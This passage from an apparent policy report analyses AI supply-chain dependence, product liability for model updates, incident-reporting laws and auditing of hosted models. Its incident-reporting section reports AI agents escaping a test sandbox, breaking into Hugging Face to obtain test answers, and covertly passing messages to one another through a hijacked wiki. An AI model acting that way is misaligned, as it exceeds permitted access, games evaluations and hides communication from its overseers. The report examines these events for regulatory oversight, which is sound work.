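CERRE concludes that once Article 25(4) of the Act covers a supplier, the two companies can decide by contract how to cooperate but can't agree to drop the duty. Model terms from the AI Office would help B most if they included a minimum notice period, because this is the term a small customer is least likely to get on its own.

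### Dependence on a few suppliers

Even a good contract can't keep a service running when its supplier fails. In the British survey, outside suppliers provided 39% of all AI systems in 2026, up from 17% in 2022. Among the systems that matter most to the firms, the share rose from 35% in 2024 to 53%. About 40% of respondents regard dependence on critical suppliers as a high or severe concern, and 63% expect to within three years.

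A second supplier helps only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the first. Suppose B can reach A's model through two hosts, each unavailable 0.5% of the time. With one host, B would be without service for about 44 hours a year. With two that fail independently, it would be without service for only about 13 minutes. But a second host doesn't help if the model itself is withdrawn, as Fable 5 was in June 2026. To prepare for that, B would need another developer's model. It would have to test that model in advance with its own instructions and cut-off, and retest whenever either model changes. Many small firms will decide that this costs too much.

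Financial regulators have gone furthest in dealing with this dependence. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, financial firms keep registers of their technology suppliers. EU supervisors combine these registers to find the suppliers that many firms depend on. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first designations of critical suppliers on 18 November 2025. HSF Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA* reports that 19 companies were designated. They include AWS, Google, Microsoft, Bloomberg, IBM and Orange, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*.

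Supervisors can examine how these companies manage risk, report incidents, use subcontractors and protect their systems, as Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) explains. There are only about 30 supervisors, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*, so they will have to choose carefully what to examine.

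Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury designates the suppliers, and the Bank of England and two other regulators oversee them. The need for it became clearer in October 2025, when a cloud outage affected many financial firms, as Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* recalls. The Treasury has now designated nine:

| Designated | Companies |
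|---|---|
| July 2026 | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
| November 2026 | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 |

Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the government expects the number of critical third parties to remain small. According to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, regulators can demand information, assess a supplier's resilience and make rules for it, but only for services the financial system depends on. Under both regimes, banks and insurers are still responsible for managing risks from their suppliers.

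Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine third parties Britain has designated, although some of the nine host other developers' models. Still, in July 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee linked rapid advances in frontier AI to greater cyber and operational risks, and said they made it more important to put the regime into practice, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*.

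The British regime focuses on whether a service can withstand disruption and recover from it. That would help a bank whose AI system goes down for a day. It is less suited to a model that answers every request on time but starts rejecting sound loan applications after an update. People might not treat this as a disruption, because the service is still running. To cover such cases, regulators would need to count a harmful change in a model's behaviour as an operational failure and require hosts to give notice of changes.

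DORA's registers would be worth copying outside finance. If the makers of hiring tools had to register the model and host behind each product, a regulator could see how many employers depended on A and whom to warn when one of them found a fault.

### Upstream or downstream

People who want to put more duties upstream, on A, point first to its control over the model. A chooses the training data, alters the weights and can correct a fault for everyone. It also usually has more money and expertise than its customers. Suppose 500 firms build on A's model and each would need 20 days to test for the same weakness. Together they would spend 10,000 days, while A might test for it thoroughly in 200. A firm that found the weakness still couldn't repair the model.

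The case for placing duties on downstream companies starts with their knowledge of how the AI is used. Hacker and Holweg contrast a model that writes a humorous birthday poem with the same model giving mental health advice. Company A can't test every way its 500 customers might use the model, and most of them may be using it harmlessly. CERRE warns that heavy duties on suppliers of general-purpose AI would extend the high-risk rules to the whole digital economy. Suppliers might then refuse to serve medicine or other sensitive fields, where AI could do a great deal of good.

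Teichmann proposes dividing duties according to four principles: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. These don't always point to the same company. If A's update lowers the scores of CVs with gaps, A controlled the change and is more capable of repairing it, but B was better able to foresee the harm to applicants. Both benefit from selling the service. The principles are more useful for assigning particular tasks than for deciding who is responsible overall. A should test for general weaknesses and warn its customers about them, and B should test whether the tool ranks people fairly.

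Meyers and colleagues see sense in making one company mainly responsible before a product goes on sale, so that several don't repeat the same work. After launch, they would require every company in the chain to share what the others need to resolve a problem. This suits hosted AI well, because any of the four companies may be the first to see a fault.

Sharing information doesn't settle who pays for an update. A chooses when to change the model, and its customers must currently pay to retest or go without testing. A better rule would require A to announce the change and keep the old version available long enough for builders in high-risk fields to test the new one. A would pay for extra servers for a few weeks, unless it charged those customers for them. B would still do the testing, since only B has the 10,000 old applications and knows what a fair ranking of them looks like.

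## Who pays when an AI service causes harm

A company that loses money because of a supplier's update can seek compensation under its contract. A patient or a rejected job applicant usually has no contract with anyone in the supply chain and has to rely on liability law, where the outcome depends heavily on whether AI counts as a product or a service.

### Products, services and advice

Someone who sues a manufacturer over a faulty kettle must prove that the kettle was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Lawyers call this strict liability, or liability without fault. The EU has had it for products since 1985, and most US states have a version of it. Claims over services usually require proof of fault. For example, a patient who sues a surgeon must prove that the surgeon took less care than a competent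 colleague would have.

A developer may test an update thoroughly, release it in stages and still miss a fault that injures someone. Under a fault rule it would probably pay nothing, because it behaved as a careful company would, but under strict liability it would have to pay. A fault rule also requires the victim to find out what the developer tested and how its staff weighed the results, and outsiders often can't even tell which version was running.

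Courts also distinguish products from information. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours. The columnist had meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the harm came from the advice and not from the paper. A US appeals court had ruled similarly in 1991, in a case brought by readers who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice supplies information, as the column did, but it also resembles a manufactured product such as a kettle.

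### The new EU directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules for products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. (The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* moved the start date one day earlier.) The directive treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it through the cloud, and an AI provider as a manufacturer. It doesn't cover services as such, but a digital service counts as a component if a product can't perform one of its functions without it. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

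These rules also apply to very small firms. Januschewsky (2026) argues in *Neue Produkthaftung* that they matter more than the AI Act to small Austrian businesses that write their own software. Januschewsky works in communications, has built tools with Claude Code and is about to test a first app for other users. The argument is plausible because the AI Act imposes few requirements on low-risk apps, while the directive does not exempt low-risk products.

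A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning. They normally judge the product as of the time it went on the market. But if the manufacturer keeps control after that, they judge it as of the time the manufacturer gave up control. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates. A developer therefore normally controls a hosted model until the model is retired, and a court could judge a service launched in 2027 by what people were entitled to expect in 2029. A better version does not by itself make the old one defective.

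Control also takes away a standard defence. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It can't use this defence if the defect is due to any of these, within its control:

- software, including updates
- a connected digital service
- the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe
- a substantial modification

The preamble explains the third item mainly in terms of security holes, and excuses a manufacturer whose customer fails to install an update. That excuse does little for the host of an AI service, since its customers have nothing to install. The directive creates no separate duty to issue updates, so a manufacturer may decide not to fix a hole, but it has to pay if someone is injured as a result.

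Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced knowledge available. For a kettle, that means the knowledge available when it went on sale. If the manufacturer still controls the product, the preamble refers to the whole period of control. If researchers publish a new way around a model's filter in March, the developer might use this defence for an injury in February but would struggle to use it for one in June.

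Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes liable as a manufacturer. For high-risk AI, the AI Act's test determines which modifications are substantial. The modifier can avoid liability by proving that the harm relates to a part it didn't change. This defence makes sense for a car with new brakes, but fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on subjects that weren't in the new training data, so a modifier may find it very hard to show that any part of the model was unaffected.

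The directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for certain kinds of harm:

| Covered | Left out |
|---|---|
| Death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Discrimination |
| Damage to property, unless its owner uses it only for work | Damage to the defective product itself |
| Destruction or corruption of private data | Loss of work data, and breaches of privacy |
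| Financial losses that follow from these harms, such as lost wages | Financial losses on their own |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this to companies that sell AI agents under their own brand. They are liable without fault if an agent injures someone, but not if it loses a customer's money.

### An update that injures someone

In a hypothetical case, firm M launches an app in January 2027 that reads a diabetic's glucose sensor and sets the dose on an insulin pump. The app uses developer A's model through an alias. In June 2028, A releases an update that occasionally turns 1.5 units into 15. One user receives ten times the right dose and spends a week in hospital.

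The user can claim from M. A tenfold overdose is an obvious malfunction, so the court presumes that the app is defective. It also presumes that the defect caused the harm, because dangerously low blood sugar is a typical result of too much insulin. M may try to rebut both presumptions. It is unlikely to succeed with its most natural argument, that the app worked when it went on sale and A broke it later. M arguably consented to A's updates in advance by choosing an alias, which puts the updates within M's control. M can't rely on a waiver in its terms of use either, because contracts cannot limit liability to an injured person.

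The user can also claim from A, as the manufacturer of a defective component. A can avoid liability by proving that M's design caused the defect, for example if M's software removed the decimal point before sending the figure. If both are liable, the user can recover the full amount from either.

Suppose M pays the patient €80,000 in full compensation and then seeks reimbursement from A. National law and their contract determine how much M can recover. If a valid term caps A's liability at the €6,000 that M paid in fees last year, M bears the other €74,000, even though A made the faulty update.

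Proof is harder if the dose was only 20% too high. The patient must first present enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order M to disclose the evidence it has, and to compile documents if necessary. If M fails to comply, the court presumes a defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect is likely, or that it is a likely cause of the harm, without explaining how the model works.

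These rules apply to evidence that the defendant has. The European Parliament and Council left disclosure by third parties to national law. So if only the host has the record of which version set the dose, a claimant who sues M may not get it.

The directive's time limit suits goods such as kettles better than services. The right to compensation generally ends ten years after a product goes on the market. A substantial modification restarts the period, but an ordinary update does not. If M made only ordinary updates until 2038, a faulty one released that year could injure people who had no claim under the directive. A court might avoid this result by treating each new subscription as a separate product, or the dangerous update as a substantial modification, but the text doesn't clearly support either approach. The same uncertainty affects services launched before 9 December 2026, which stay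 under the 1985 rules until someone substantially modifies them.

The legal position would also be less clear if M's app gave the dose as advice in a chat. The preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. It also makes a manufacturer liable for a product's harmful behaviour if the manufacturer designed the product to be able to develop unexpected behaviour. The second rule seems to fit a chatbot better, since no author wrote the advice and the developer's training and filters shaped it. European courts still have to decide this.

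### An applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects

Suppose A's update makes firm B's hiring tool mark down applicants with gaps in employment, and employer D never interviews a well-qualified bookkeeper who took three years off to raise children. B's tool is a product, and the update may have made it worse. But the directive excludes the bookkeeper's lost salary, because that loss does not follow from an injury, and it explicitly excludes discrimination. If the rejection led to diagnosed depression, the directive would cover that harm, but the bookkeeper would still have to prove that a ranking tool lacked the *safety* the public is entitled to expect.

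Other laws, such as EU equality law, may help the bookkeeper. If the bookkeeper presents facts that suggest discrimination, D has to prove that it didn't discriminate. Such facts are difficult to get. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to know whether the employer had hired someone else, although a refusal to give any information could count against the employer.

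Data protection law might also apply to B. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the same court held that a company that calculates credit scores is itself making an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. B could likewise be making an automated decision if D interviews only applicants above the cut-off.

All of these claims require that someone broke a specific rule. If a random error gives an applicant a low score, with no discrimination or misuse of data, the applicant may have no claim against anyone, since employers generally don't have to interview the best candidate.

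### National laws and a withdrawn proposal

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will miss the deadline. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the coalition press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky reports that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament as of 4 December.

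If a country is late in writing an EU directive into national law, its residents are worse off, because a person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Someone injured in Austria in January would have to rely on existing Austrian law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as the Austrian law's wording allows.

National laws will also differ where the directive allows it. Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to exclude the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany keeps it for most products. If a model has a fault that nobody could have found, its developer could have to pay an injured person in Helsinki but not one in Berlin.

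In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. This might have helped the bookkeeper get B's records, but the bookkeeper would normally still have had to prove that someone was at fault.

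The proposal had critics in Parliament from the start of 2025. BABL AI's *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks* describes a draft committee opinion in which Kosma Złotowski called the rules "premature and unnecessary" until the effects of the AI Act and the new product rules were known. According to Stieffatre's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of the proposal, replied that companies already faced 27 different national liability laws and might benefit from a common one. The Commission announced in February that it intended to withdraw the proposal and did so on 6 October. In December, Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected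 proposal for legal action*.

Socialists and Greens reopened the argument in Parliament on 22 October 2026 by calling for new liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak, who compared AI to an exploding phone charger: "We call it cheap, dangerous junk". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, blamed the withdrawal on reluctant national governments and pointed to the AI Act and the new product rules.

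Kokalari and Síkela have a good answer for M's patient but not for the bookkeeper. The AI Act works mainly through fines, and as the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei points out, a fine can punish a company without compensating its victims. The split also runs within Kokalari's own centre-right group, where Voss proposed an international inspection regime that would include liability.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Stanciuc reports that he did so after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. Such a framework could fill a gap, because the victims of these attacks are often companies, which the new directive does not compensate.

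### What North American courts have decided

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and judges have disagreed about whether software is a product. The best-known AI case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to characters on the Character.AI app, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product so far as the harm came from its design, such as the lack of age checks, and not from the ideas its characters expressed. She also let a claim proceed against Google as an alleged component supplier. A court that applied the same reasoning to M's app could hold A responsible for its model.

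The decision was about whether the claims could proceed, so the judge assumed that Garcia's account of the facts was true. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury or an appeal court could consider the question. Other judges can therefore adopt the argument in *Garcia*, but they don't have to follow it.

A later case concerns changes after launch. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, claiming strict liability and negligence. Their amended complaint alleges that OpenAI relaxed its rules for conversations about self-harm in the year before his death. OpenAI denies responsibility. If a court accepted the parents' theory, the dates and wording of a company's internal instructions would become evidence of a defect.

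*Walters v. OpenAI* shows how a fault rule can protect a developer. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the claim and had seen warnings about errors. The court also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, given its efforts to reduce such errors. Warnings protect a manufacturer less under the EU directive, because they can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

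*Mobley v. Workday* is more relevant to the rejected bookkeeper than any of these. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and was rejected each time. One rejection came in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. Workday argued that it only supplied software and that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. In May 2025 she allowed the age discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

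Mobley's main theory is disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group more than others. He doesn't have to prove that Workday was careless or intended to discriminate. The rulings do not establish that the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does. Under Judge Lin's reasoning, B could be liable for a tool that filters out older applicants even if A's update caused the problem. A would probably be safer, since no employer asked A to screen anyone.

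In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could book a flight and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected that argument in February 2024, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812.

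The ruling came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts, but its approach makes claims easier for customers. Moffatt didn't have to find out who had built the chatbot or whether an update had caused the error. Because his claim was for carelessness, he could also recover a purely financial loss, which the EU directive would not cover.

Lawmakers have started writing similar principles into statutes. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Another California law, SB 243, lets people injured by violations of its rules on companion chatbots sue for at least $1,000 per violation. In Congress, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products under federal law and treat a deployer that substantially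 modifies a system as its developer. The bill is close to the EU's approach and would settle the question *Garcia* left open.

### Strict liability, fault or a mixture

Supporters of strict liability often argue that developers know more about their systems than victims do and can spread the cost of accidents across all their customers. Rapid growth in use adds another argument for strict liability, because a fault rule gives companies a reason to be careful but no reason to consider how much of a risky activity they carry out. The economist Steven Shavell made this point about accidents in general in 1980.

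Suppose a developer takes every reasonable precaution and its service still injures one person per 100 million requests. At 10 billion requests a year, it injures 100 people. If traffic grows 4.6-fold, as Google's API traffic did in a year, it injures 460 a year. The developer owes the injured people nothing under a fault rule, however large the service becomes. Full strict liability requires it to compensate all of them, which gives it a reason to raise prices or withdraw from uses where injuries are common.

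The EU directive does not go that far. A claimant still has to prove a defect or benefit from a presumption of one, and a service that makes one harmful error in 100 million requests may be as safe as the public is entitled to expect. If judges base that expectation on what a reasonable developer could have achieved, strict liability will closely resemble a fault rule with easier proof.

The main objection to liability for updates is that it may discourage companies from making them. Whether it does depends on what happens to a company that leaves a fault alone. Suppose a known fault is likely to cause €500,000 of harm. A fix costs €50,000 and has a 5% chance of causing a new fault that does €2 million of harm, so the expected harm from the fix is €100,000.

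| Liability rule | Expected cost of leaving the fault | Expected cost of fixing it |
|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €50,000 |
| Only for harm from updates | €0 | €150,000 |
| For harm from updates and from missing updates | €500,000 | €150,000 |
| For both, but only if the company was careless | €500,000 | €50,000 |

The fourth row assumes that a court would consider it careless to ignore a known fault and would accept that the fix was properly tested. The worry is justified under the second rule, because fixing the fault makes the company worse off. It does not arise under the third rule, which resembles the directive's treatment of safety updates. The fault rule also leads the company to fix the problem, but anyone injured by a careful fix receives no compensation.

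Optional improvements are a harder case because liability could discourage manufacturers from releasing them. Suppose diagnostic software misses 80 out of 1,000 blood clots but is still good enough not to count as defective. An update would reduce the misses to 50, but ten of those would be clots that the old version caught. The manufacturer owes nothing for the original 80 misses, so the update saves it no compensation. It might have to pay the ten patients, though, if a court decided that the new version was defective for people like them. A cautious manufacturer might therefore keep the worse version. Courts can make this less likely by looking at a product's overall safety, but then they may overlook an update that makes the product much worse for a small group.

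Strict liability also does little when the liable company can't pay in full. As with an indemnity, B can pay only what it has, so its victims may lose most of their compensation. B also has less reason to prevent a €5 million loss than a company that could pay for it. Insurance would help, but insurers set prices from past claims, which are a poor guide to the risks of a model that has changed since. The directive allows countries to create compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, but doesn't require them to.

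Most actual proposals are mixtures. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems* describes a July 2025 study which concluded that neither the new product rules nor the withdrawn proposal dealt adequately with high-risk AI. Extending strict liability to all high-risk systems would cover B's tool, but courts would then have to decide what an applicant lost. If 200 people applied for one job, at most one would have got it, so a court would have to estimate each person's chance.

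A mixed system could keep strict liability for physical injury, where a defect is easier to recognise, and use fault-based liability for wrong decisions about jobs or loans, with fault presumed when a company can't account for what it did. An applicant who showed that B's tool had probably scored them wrongly would not have to prove carelessness. B would have to pay compensation unless it produced the version that ranked them and its test results for that version. This rule would be fairly cheap for a builder that reran its old applications after each update, but expensive for one that used an alias and never checked.

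## Monitoring, incident reports and audits after launch

People can claim compensation for a harmful update only after someone has noticed the harm. Four tools help companies and governments find and correct faults in AI services that are already in use:

| Tool | What people observe | Who sees it | What triggers action | Who can stop or reverse the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Samples of use, repeated tests, complaints | The company that runs that part of the service | A result outside a set limit | The same company, if it controls the faulty part |
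| Incident reports | Harm, or in some cases a near miss | The company, then a public authority | The legal definition of an incident | The company, or an authority with the power to order it |
| Audits | Internal records, systems and staff | An outside auditor | A date or a major change | The company, since an auditor can only report or withdraw approval |
| Safety cases | The evidence behind each safety claim | The company and its reviewers | A change that makes the evidence out of date | Whoever approves releases |

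### What each company can monitor

Reading a random sample of traffic is a poor way for a developer to find rare faults. Suppose a developer handles 10 million requests a day and its staff review 10,000 of them. A fault that affects one request in 100,000 occurs 100 times a day but appears in the sample only about once every ten days.

A could instead run an automated classifier on every request. If the classifier catches half of the failures and wrongly flags one ordinary request in 1,000, it finds about 50 failures a day among 10,000 false alarms. Staff can't read all the flagged requests, but a sample of 1,000 of them would contain about five failures, while 1,000 requests chosen at random from all traffic would almost certainly contain none.

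Reading individual answers won't reveal a bias, because each score can look reasonable on its own. To detect one, Builder B needs to rerun its 10,000 old applications. If each takes 3,000 tokens and the model costs $3 per million tokens, a run costs $90, so B could afford one every week. Complaints are useful for finding faults that nobody thought to test for, as with Anthropic's server problems in 2025. They are much less useful in hiring, where applicants seldom see their scores.

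Privacy limits what each company can learn. Host C handles the full text of every CV, but its contract may forbid staff to read it or require C to delete it as soon as the model has produced its output. B keeps the scores but usually doesn't know applicants' sex or ethnicity. Employer D may know both, and could send B monthly counts of men and women above and below the cut-off without sharing anyone's file. But if only one woman applied in a month, the count would reveal her result, so B would have to combine counts from several months or employers.

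In 2024 Anthropic described a tool called Clio, a partial solution for chatbots. A model summarises conversations and groups similar ones, so staff can study patterns without reading anyone's messages. Clio leaves out groups with too few users, because staff might be able to identify those users. This protects privacy but also hides rare failures, which may matter most.

The companies also differ in what they can do about a fault. A or C can restore an old version for everyone, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. B can go back only if A still offers the old version, and D can only stop using the tool.

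### The reporting rules compared

Monitoring inside one company doesn't warn anyone else, which is one reason for reporting incidents to an authority. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made this compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Several more laws have followed:

| Rule | Who | What counts | Deadline | To whom | In force? |
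|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Data on performance throughout the system's life, with or without an incident | None, as collection is continuous under a written plan | The provider keeps the data | In practice from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | National market surveillance authority | As for Article 72 |
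| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models have systemic risk | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days depending on severity, 5 for a cybersecurity breach | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | Yes, since January 2026 |
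| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | The same definition as California | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | From January 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products | Security holes that attackers are using, and severe security incidents | Warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours, final report later | National cybersecurity team and the EU agency ENISA | Yes, since September 2026 |

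The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that only the provider has to report under Article 73. Under the Code, the company should follow its first report with an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the July 2026 postponement covers only sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's third chapter. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, so the postponement does not apply to them. But they will probably have little effect until the postponed sections apply, because those sections define which systems are high-risk.

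Suppose B discovers in 2028 that A's update has made B's tool mark down applicants who took time off to raise children. This may breach EU equality law, so B would have to tell the national authority within 15 days of establishing the link. A would not have to report this in California, because nobody died or was injured. The Cyber Resilience Act wouldn't apply either, because nobody attacked the tool.

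### What companies have reported so far

The first big test of these rules was OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that OpenAI had turned off the usual safety classifiers and confined the agents to a sandbox, a closed computing environment without internet access. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped them days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

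An official at California's Office of Emergency Services told lawmakers in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think the attack may have met some of these conditions but doubt that it met them all.

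They also identify a circular problem. The law requires a report only if a model used deception and the risk has risen, but it may take a detailed investigation to find out whether either is true. Even then, a report needs little more than a date and a short summary. It would not have to cover how hard the sandbox was to escape or how long OpenAI took to notice. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

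OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the AI Act required this report but may not require reports of future incidents. The reporting duty applies to models on the EU market, and Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Act exempts testing before a model reaches that market. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal one that it never released.

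A second case did produce a formal report. OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes the filing as the first serious incident report since the Commission gained its power to fine developers. Outside researchers had found the posts, and no measurable harm is known. The Commission won't disclose when OpenAI filed, so outsiders can't judge whether it did so "without undue delay", as the law requires.

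The AI Office has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, after it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report. A spokesman for the Commission said in September that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. For a hosted model, a recall would mean switching it off for European customers.

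California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended a similar power in November, along with independent testing and wider incident reporting, but these recommendations are not law. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) explains that the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

The public can't yet tell how many reports California has received. The state must publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027, according to the security company ObjectSecurity. The statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the emergency office to leave out from them anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

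Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report unexpected behaviour and security failures even if nobody has been harmed. In urgent cases, a company could send a brief notice first and the details later. This seems right, because a notice of a few lines takes little effort to write. The state would get many more reports, most of them unimportant, and would need staff to sort them. But it could ask detailed questions only about the few that look serious.

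### Audits at different speeds

An auditor's findings about a hosted model can become misleading within days. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore propose matching each check to how fast its subject changes:

- Auditors would review slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, in depth at regular intervals.
- A new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review.
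- Automated tools would continuously check fast-moving matters, such as API behaviour and settings.

Each finding would list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically if any of them failed. Suppose an auditor finds that A's assistant refuses 96% of a fixed set of dangerous requests, as long as the weights, system prompt and filter stay the same. If A edits the prompt, the finding lapses until the software has rerun the requests. A finding that A's safety staff can delay a launch would still stand. Outsiders currently can't confirm which version customers are using, but an auditor with access to A's servers could.

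Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels aren't feasible yet. The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and, soon, the second for the leading developers.

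The Hugging Face attack shows why the terms of access matter. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate it. Mission Local reports that they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the problem. OpenAI had no legal duty to let anyone in, so it could set these terms. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that companies can't negotiate away.

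Illinois will be the first US state to require audits of large frontier developers. SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires an independent audit every year from 2028. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming in several states around published safety frameworks, and Illinois will also require independent checks of them. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a draft of that state's SB 53 would have required annual audits after a delay, to give a young industry time to grow, but the final law left them out.

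If a developer updates its model every month, an annual auditor who tests only the current version examines one of the year's twelve. The auditor would learn more by picking several past updates at random and checking whether the developer tested each one as its own rules require.

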